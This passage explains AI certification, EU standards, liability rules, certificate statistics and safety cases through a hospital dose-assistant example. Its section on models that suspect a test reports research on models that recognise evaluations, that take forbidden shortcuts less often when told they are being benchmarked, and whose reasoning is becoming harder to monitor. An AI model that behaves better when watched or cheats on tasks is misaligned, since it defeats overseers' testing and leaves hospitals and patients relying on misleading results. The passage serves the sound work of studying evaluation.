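The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard for Article 17, EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the citation.

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. The hospital could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a user of AI, but EN 18286 is written for its suppliers. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue whatever objectives it chooses for its AI work, while EN 18286 is meant to help it meet regulatory requirements. The supplier's procedures therefore have to cover serious-incident reports and the Act's technical documentation, among other things, even if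 its managers would have given these low priority.

EN 18286 is a management-system standard, and following it creates no presumption that the product meets Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything." Even for Article 17, a lawyer could dispute whether a supplier that follows EN 18286 has a formal presumption, because Article 40, as adopted in 2024, grants one for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the duty to have a quality system lies outside that range. The supplier will still have very good evidence for Article 17.

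The standards that deal more directly with the AI system are not ready. The table pairs the standards listed by Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's site on standards and quality, with the articles of the Act that each one mainly concerns.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
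| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

The supplier of scan-reading software has the most to gain from prEN 18281, because its software analyses images. The title refers to methods for evaluating accuracy, which would make two suppliers' miss rates easier to compare. But the hospital may still have to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable, because a method for measuring miss rates doesn't set a limit on them.

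All this work is late. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity.

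The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that late standards and late national arrangements for assessment made compliance more burdensome than the legislature had expected. The Omnibus moved the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The hospital's recruitment software will therefore come under the rules eight months before its scan-reading software does.

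The Omnibus also lets the Commission exempt regulated products from particular AI Act requirements where sector law already gives equal protection. A supplier of medical software should watch for such decisions, since they could change what its assessor has to check.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If a draft skips the vote, comments from its enquiry are not addressed until the next version. The drawback is that providers could meanwhile rely on the first version, including any mistakes reviewers had already pointed out.

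A presumption of conformity gives legal force to standards that private committees draft, and companies that will have to follow the standards can sit on those committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the work on AI standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the subject with the Commission in November. Public access to standards has improved somewhat since 2024, when the EU Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required the release of four standards, three on toy safety and one on detecting nickel released from coated items.

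### Certificates under data-protection law

The GDPR regulates an activity, the processing of personal data, and its certificates cover that activity. Under Article 42, they help demonstrate that "processing operations" comply with the regulation. At the scan-reading service, these operations would include receiving, storing and analysing patients' scans, and deleting them on time.

The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data-protection authorities work together, says in its Guidelines 1/2018 on certification that an assessment should consider the personal data, the technical systems that process them and the procedures around the processing. The certifier can also examine governance if it belongs to a particular operation. The Board's example is a procedure for handling complaints when an employer processes staff data to pay salaries. A company's general privacy arrangements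 would not be enough.

Under Article 43 of the GDPR, a national accreditation body that accredits certifiers must use ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products, processes and services, together with extra requirements from the data-protection authority. The authority or the European Data Protection Board must also approve the certification criteria. A certificate for a privacy management system, such as one under ISO/IEC 27701, does not qualify, because its certifier works under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and no authority has approved ISO/IEC 27701 as a set of GDPR criteria. OpenAI's certificate under ISO/IEC 27701 may be a sign of careful work on privacy, but it is not a GDPR certificate. Europrivacy, which the Board approved in 2022 as the first European Data Protection Seal, does qualify.

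A GDPR certificate brings modest legal benefits. The certificate lasts at most three years and does not reduce the holder's responsibility for complying. The hospital could use it as part of its evidence that it chose a trustworthy supplier to handle its patients' data. The authority must also take the certificate into account when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. It would presumably not reduce the fine much if it found that the holder had ignored the certified procedures for months.

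A GDPR certificate is more specific than a management-system certificate because of what it certifies. But it covers how a service handles data, not how well it reads scans, so a service could process every scan lawfully and still miss half the tumours.

### Recognised frameworks in American state laws

American states have been more willing to reward good management directly. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, an early example, gives a company sued after a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family or one of several NIST documents. The company must prove conformity, but it does not need a certificate.

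Colorado's 2024 act brought the idea to high-risk AI, with the aim of preventing algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It offered a defence to a company that both discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A certified company that had not discovered the discrimination could not have used the defence.

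In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes. The defence in the 2024 text may therefore no longer be available, and a company hoping to rely on it would need to read the statute now in force.

Texas has a similar provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act prohibits a short list of practices, including developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A company can escape liability if it discovers its violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk-management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as such a framework. A company that discovers its violation through testing or outside feedback can escape liability without following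 a framework.

These laws give companies credit for following certain documents, but compliance with some of them is hard to check. NIST's AI framework is voluntary guidance, so two experts could disagree in court about whether a company had "complied" with it. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to show because the standard sets requirements, and an outside auditor may already have checked the company against them. This could make a certificate attractive to defendants even where the statutes don't require one.

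California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions standards but does not reward developers for meeting them. It applies to developers of frontier models and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe in it how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001 or treat a certificate as proof of safety.

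California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework said that it audits its safety procedures every year under ISO/IEC 42001, and it stopped doing so without saying so, it could be in breach, and the state could enforce the commitment. Colorado's scheme, by contrast, used standards to help protect companies that followed them.

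### Should good management protect a company in court?

Supporters of such protection can argue that it gives companies a reason to act before anybody gets hurt. A regulator cannot inspect every AI system, and a supplier may not know what a court will later consider reasonable care. A published standard gives the supplier definite steps to follow. Injuries fell by about a fifth at workplaces that obtained OHSAS 18001 certificates, which offers some support for the argument, although selection may explain part of the drop. Protection that depends on finding and fixing faults also removes a reason not to look for them, because without it a company's record of a fault could be used as evidence against the company.

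Protection from liability can also remove a supplier's reason to be careful. Suppose a supplier of scan-reading software expects to pay €400,000 a year in damages for missed tumours. A serious safety programme would cost €100,000 a year and halve the damages, so the supplier would adopt it and reduce its total cost to €300,000. Now suppose the law frees certified suppliers from all damages, and a management system that exists mostly on paper costs €40,000 and is enough to get certified. The paper system is now the cheapest choice. Twice as many patients are harmed as under the serious programme, and they bear the losses themselves.

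None of the AI laws described here goes that far, and a good auditor should refuse to certify a management system that exists only on paper. But auditors check only samples and their clients pay them, and legal protection would make a lenient certifier much more valuable to those clients. That protection would particularly attract companies that expect to be sued, much as TRUSTe's seal attracted dubious websites. A court would also have to check the certificate's scope. According to the AIQI Consortium, the "organisation" that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to can be a single department, which may not be the one that built the harmful system.

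Colorado's condition solves much of this problem. In the example, a supplier whose system exists only on paper would find and cure few of its faults, so it would save little and the serious programme would again be cheaper. The GDPR's approach is also reasonable, because an authority that treats a certificate as one factor among several can first look at what happened and then decide how much weight to give it. Both are better than automatic protection, but they leave companies less certain of the outcome, and certainty was one of the main attractions.

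A legislature could also keep the protection but require more specific evidence. To use the defence, the supplier might have to produce the risk assessment and test results for the version that missed the patient's tumour, and prove that they predate its release. A supplier with a working management system would have these records on file.

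## What three certificates would show about one AI system

A hospital has to choose a product before anyone is harmed, often with little to go on except the papers in the supplier's bid, whereas a court can later ask for the test results of the version that harmed a patient. Suppose the hospital wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions about medicine doses. A nurse might write that a patient weighs 60 kilograms and has poor kidney function, and ask how much of an antibiotic to give. The supplier buys access to a large developer's language model, trains it further on dosing questions with approved answers, connects it to a database of medicines and sells the combination as a cloud service.

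This imaginary supplier has three ordinary documents: a certificate for its development process under a scheme like LNE's, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security and availability for the year to 31 December. The table assumes that all three assessors did their work properly.

| | Process certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
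| What it attests | The supplier's way of developing and maintaining AI meets the scheme's requirements | The supplier's AI management system meets the standard, within the stated scope | In the auditor's opinion, the supplier's controls were suitable and worked during the year |
| What the assessor sampled | Project records and interviews | Policies, records and interviews across the organisation | Records of changes, access and backups |
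| When it lapses | After three years, with audits at 12 and 24 months | After three years, with an audit every year | It has no expiry date, but the opinion stops at 31 December |
| Bad training data | Could catch it in the supplier's own data, but not in the developer's | Could catch it if the auditor samples the data controls | Very unlikely to catch it |
| A risk nobody owns | Could catch it if it arises during development | The likeliest of the three to catch it | Could catch it if it concerns security or availability |
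| An outage | Very unlikely to catch the causes | Could find that nobody planned for one | Could find weak backup or recovery controls |
| A wrong dose | Could find that the testing was poor | Could find that nobody tracks errors | Very unlikely to catch it |
| A silent model update | Could find that the supplier doesn't check for changes | Could find that the developer never agreed to give notice | Could catch the supplier's own unapproved changes, but probably not the developer's |

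The last two rows should worry the hospital most. All three assessors could finish their work without ever asking the assistant for a dose. If the developer replaces the model in March under the same name, the supplier's list of changes will not include the replacement, so an auditor who samples from that list cannot select it.

### How far a certificate should move belief

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. To apply it to a certificate, the hospital needs to know what share of systems are safe and how often safe and unsafe ones get certified. Nobody has measured these figures for any AI certificate, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 80% of dose assistants are acceptably safe, and that 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones get certified.

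Out of 1,000 assistants, 800 are safe, and 720 of those have the certificate. Another 200 are unsafe, and 120 of those have it too. The hospital is therefore choosing from 840 certified assistants, of which 720 are safe:

P(safe, given a certificate) = (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.72 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 86%

The certificate has raised the probability from 80% to about 86%, which is worth having, but one certified assistant in seven is still unsafe.

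The calculation is easier to adapt using odds. The odds start at 4 to 1 that the assistant is safe. Safe assistants are 1.5 times as likely as unsafe ones to have the certificate (90 ÷ 60), so the odds become 6 to 1. If both kinds pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and the certificate doesn't change the odds, whether the pass rate is 30% or 95%. A stricter audit that still passed 90% of safe assistants but only 10% of unsafe ones would have a ratio of 9 and raise the probability to about 97%. The ratio can also be below 1, as it apparently was for TRUSTe's privacy seal. If 60% of safe assistants and 90% of unsafe ones had the certificate, the hospital should lower its estimate to 73% on seeing it.

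The lack of a certificate can be informative too. In the first example, 160 assistants have none and half of those are unsafe, so a hospital should be wary of them. But that depends on certificates being common. If only 9% of safe assistants and 6% of unsafe ones had one, a certificate would raise the probability that an assistant is safe from 80% to 86%, while its absence would lower it only to 79.5%. When a scheme is new and has few members, the hospital has hardly any reason to reject a supplier outside it.

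A hospital could try to estimate the ratio by asking the certifier how many applicants fail and why. But a certifier that eventually passes every applicant may be lenient, or it may have made the bad ones fix their faults first.

The ratio also varies with the kind of failure. If "unsafe" means nobody at the supplier is responsible for handling dosing errors, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might well have a ratio above 1.5. If it means the assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms, the ratio for a SOC 2 report on security and availability is probably very close to 1.

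### Three assessors and one set of documents

The ratio of 1.5 can be applied three times, once for each certificate, only if the three certificates are independent. The odds would then rise from 4:1 to 13.5:1, a probability of about 93%. Independence means that an unsafe assistant that gets past one assessor is no more likely than any other unsafe assistant to get past the next, and that the same is true among safe assistants.

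Three assessments of one company rarely meet that condition. Suppose the supplier's engineers tested the assistant on 400 questions and reported that it answered 396 correctly. The process auditor reads the report to see whether the engineers evaluated the system before release. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reads it as evidence that the company monitors performance. The SOC 2 auditor finds it attached to the approval for the latest change. All 400 questions were about adults, although the supplier also sells to children's wards. If the report doesn't mention this, all three auditors can easily miss it, and the hospital receives approvals that all depend on the same flawed test.

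In the extreme case, every assistant that gets the first certificate also gets the other two, and the probability stays at 86%. Real cases are probably in between. If 95% of the safe assistants and 90% of the unsafe ones that pass one assessment also pass the next, all three certificates raise the probability to about 87%.

Some overlap is deliberate, as when a product scheme accepts an existing AIMS certificate to avoid repeating work. ISO/IEC's draft guidelines on schemes say that a scheme's rules should specify whether assessors may use earlier results, and under what conditions. Reusing results saves money and does no harm if the buyer counts the shared evidence only once.

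The three documents add to each other where the assessors examined different things. Only the SOC 2 auditor is likely to have checked whether the supplier can restore the service from its backups, so the SOC 2 report adds evidence about outages regardless of what the other two auditors read. The hospital should consider each type of failure separately and ask which assessor examined something the others did not. For wrong doses, the most useful addition would be evidence from someone who didn't start from the supplier's own documentation.

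### What 3,000 correct answers would show

The hospital's own pharmacists could supply that evidence. Suppose they write 3,000 questions with known answers, put them to the assistant and find no answer that could harm a patient. This doesn't prove that the assistant never makes dangerous mistakes. If it makes one in a proportion *p* of its answers, the chance of a clean run of 3,000 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* so high that a clean run would have less than a 5% chance:

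(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. For any test with no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. One dangerous answer would have raised it to about 0.16%.

Even a bound of 0.1% may not be good enough. If nurses ask 2,000 questions a day, it allows up to two dangerous answers daily. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the pharmacists would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row, more than most hospitals could mark by hand.

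Still, a clean run is much stronger evidence than a certificate. Suppose that safe assistants give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions and unsafe ones once in 1,000. A safe assistant then has a 74% chance of answering 3,000 questions without giving a dangerous answer, and an unsafe assistant has a 5% chance. Because a safe assistant is about 15 times as likely to have a clean run, that result alone raises the probability that the assistant is safe from 80% to about 98%. Three certificates would raise it to 93% at most.

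These figures assume that the trials were independent. If the pharmacists chose 100 medicines and asked about each in 30 different wordings, the wording may not affect whether the assistant gives the right dose. The run is then closer to 100 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 3%. The figures also assume that the pharmacists marked the answers accurately. If they overlook half of all dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

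### Updates and unfamiliar questions

If the developer updates the model after the test, the pharmacists need to test the assistant again. At two minutes an answer, marking another 3,000 answers would take 100 hours. Rerunning 300 questions would take ten hours and would probably reveal a large deterioration, but on its own it would give a bound no tighter than 1%.

The earlier result still has some value after the update. If the assistant gives the same doses as before in answer to all 300 questions, it is reasonable to think the update changed little. How strongly the matching answers support that conclusion depends on what the developer changed, which the supplier may not know.

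The test questions may also be unrepresentative, like the laboratory scans that showed only large tumours. Pharmacists tend to include the patient's weight and kidney function, while a nurse at four in the morning may leave out both, misspell the medicine and use a local abbreviation. The test may also have no questions about children under two. If such questions make up 5% of what nurses ask and the assistant gets 4% of them dangerously wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 0.2%, twice the bound from the clean run.

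### Models that suspect a test

A tester also has to assume that the assistant treats test questions the same way it treats nurses' questions. That assumption is less safe for recent models than it used to be. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

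The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's own report on the model. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal states during automated audits, and in 43% of the audits these suggested that the model both took the situation for a test and let that shape a substantive choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse than it otherwise would have.

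Two other pieces of research give conflicting answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum writer, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests will make such models look more honest than they are.

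*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction during a long task. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that wrongly guesses the purpose of a test may therefore fail for a reason that would never arise in real use.

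These results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the test, which would prevent a hospital from allowing for it with a safety margin. More realistic tests help, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people really use models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests models for sabotage and examines whether they can tell tests from real use. Even so, after testing two of Anthropic's earlier models, the institute said it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

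All this research concerns models that act as agents or face a temptation, while a dose assistant mostly has to recall the right answer. A question that looks like part of an exam won't help it recall a dose it never learned, but might make it more careful to ask for a missing weight or check its arithmetic.

The hospital can avoid much of this problem by marking answers to real questions. During a trial, nurses would use the assistant in their normal work, and a pharmacist would check every answer before anyone gave the medicine, so there would be no separate test for the model to detect. The questions would be representative of the wards in the trial, and the answers would come from the version in service. If the pharmacist marks 500 answers a month and finds no dangerous ones, the hospital has its 3,000 after six months, provided the model does not change.

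After the trial, somebody still has to watch for errors and misbehaviour, and this may also get harder. A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have a second model read its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A pharmacist who marks a sample of doses doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, which is a good reason to keep some of the marking manual.

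### Combining the evidence in a safety case

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and says that each has limitations. Certificates do too. A safety case combines several imperfect kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Some AI companies already write safety cases, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's own.

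The best-known standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, written for self-driving vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) reported that the 281-page standard concentrates on the quality of the safety argument rather than prescribing technology and tests. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, an engineer and professor who works on the safety of such vehicles. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

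UL 4600 requires claims about the vehicle, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. It also requires certain documents, including a hazard log, which is a running list of what could go wrong. UL 4600 doesn't apply to medical software, but its approach is easy to apply to the dose assistant. A hazard log for the assistant might include a mix-up between milligrams and micrograms, or advice to take a weekly medicine every day. The supplier might claim that qualified nurses on adult wards can safely use the assistant to check doses, which depends on several smaller claims.

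| Smaller claim | Evidence for it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant very rarely gives a dangerous dose | 3,000 marked answers without a failure | Repetitive questions or careless marking |
| The questions marked were like those nurses will ask | A comparison with questions from the trial; process records showing that developers never trained on the test questions | A ward with different patients |
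| Nurses are using the version that pharmacists tested | The developer's promise to give notice of updates; the SOC 2 auditor's tests of change controls | An update that the supplier cannot see |
| Nurses catch some of the wrong doses that remain | A simulated ward exercise with wrong answers planted in it | Nurses who come to trust the assistant too much |
| Somebody will notice new errors and correct them | The ISO/IEC 42001 audit report; dated examples of past corrections | Errors that nobody reports |
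| Nurses can manage during an outage | SOC 2 results on availability; a practice day with the printed dosing guide | A guide that is out of date |

Each of the supplier's three documents supports a particular claim, so nobody has to decide what the documents are worth in general. The table also makes gaps easy to spot. If the developer won't promise to give notice of updates, the third claim is weak even if the other evidence is good, and a fourth certificate on another subject would not strengthen it.

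The nurses' role shows why the argument matters as much as the evidence. Suppose tests put the rate of dangerous answers at no more than 0.1%, and nurses in the exercise caught 90% of the planted errors. Concluding that no more than 0.01% of answers would lead to a dangerous dose assumes that nurses would catch the same share of dangerous answers in real use. But nurses are most likely to consult the assistant when they don't know the dose themselves, which is when they are least able to catch an error. A reviewer can see and challenge this assumption in a written argument, but a set of certificates doesn't require anyone to state it.

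Doubts about the smaller claims also add up. If the overall claim depends on all six, and the hospital is 95% sure of each one separately, it should be only about 74% sure that all six are true. A long, well-organised safety case can therefore justify less confidence than it appears to.

A worse danger is that the people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway and used the safety case to document that belief.

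Assessment against UL 4600 gives only partial protection from this. According to an extract from the 2020 edition, published by UL, assessors concentrate on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. The standard has long lists of points to consider, and design teams are expected to add their own. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* quotes the standard's description of its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A hospital would still want a pharmacist with no stake in the sale to spend a few days trying to disprove the supplier's argument.

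### A worked case from the Fraunhofer catalogue

Autischer and colleagues' self-assessment of the rebuilt emotion-recognition program shows how such an argument can change once somebody tests the system. They followed the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors gather documents, technical data and operating data on each criterion and use them to argue that the system meets it. This is close to a safety case, but is organised by the qualities a trustworthy system should have instead of by one claim about its use.

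The program sorts faces into four emotions, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The first version's documentation gave an accuracy of about 54%. When the team ran the model, they found that its confidence was only about 27%, even when it was right. It gave nearly equal scores to all four emotions and picked the one slightly ahead. Nobody could have learned this from the accuracy figure, although the figure was correct.

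Autischer and colleagues then changed the model, its training and its data. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% the assessment required, though part of the increase may come from testing on different images. Confidence rose to 79%, which they count as an improvement in reliability. It mostly is, but a model that is 79% confident and right 68% of the time is overconfident. A dose assistant with the same fault would present answers as certain when a nurse ought to check them.

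The new version recognised emotions correctly in only 46% of faces aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% in the younger groups. The team couldn't find more training images of older people. They still passed the program because it was made for an art installation and older people were not its main audience, but said the problem would have to be solved before the program could be certified for other uses. That decision is defensible for an artwork, and it shows why the claim should state the intended use. If the hospital's safety case for the dose assistant covers adult wards and the children's ward asks to use it too, the pharmacists have to write new questions and restart their count from zero.
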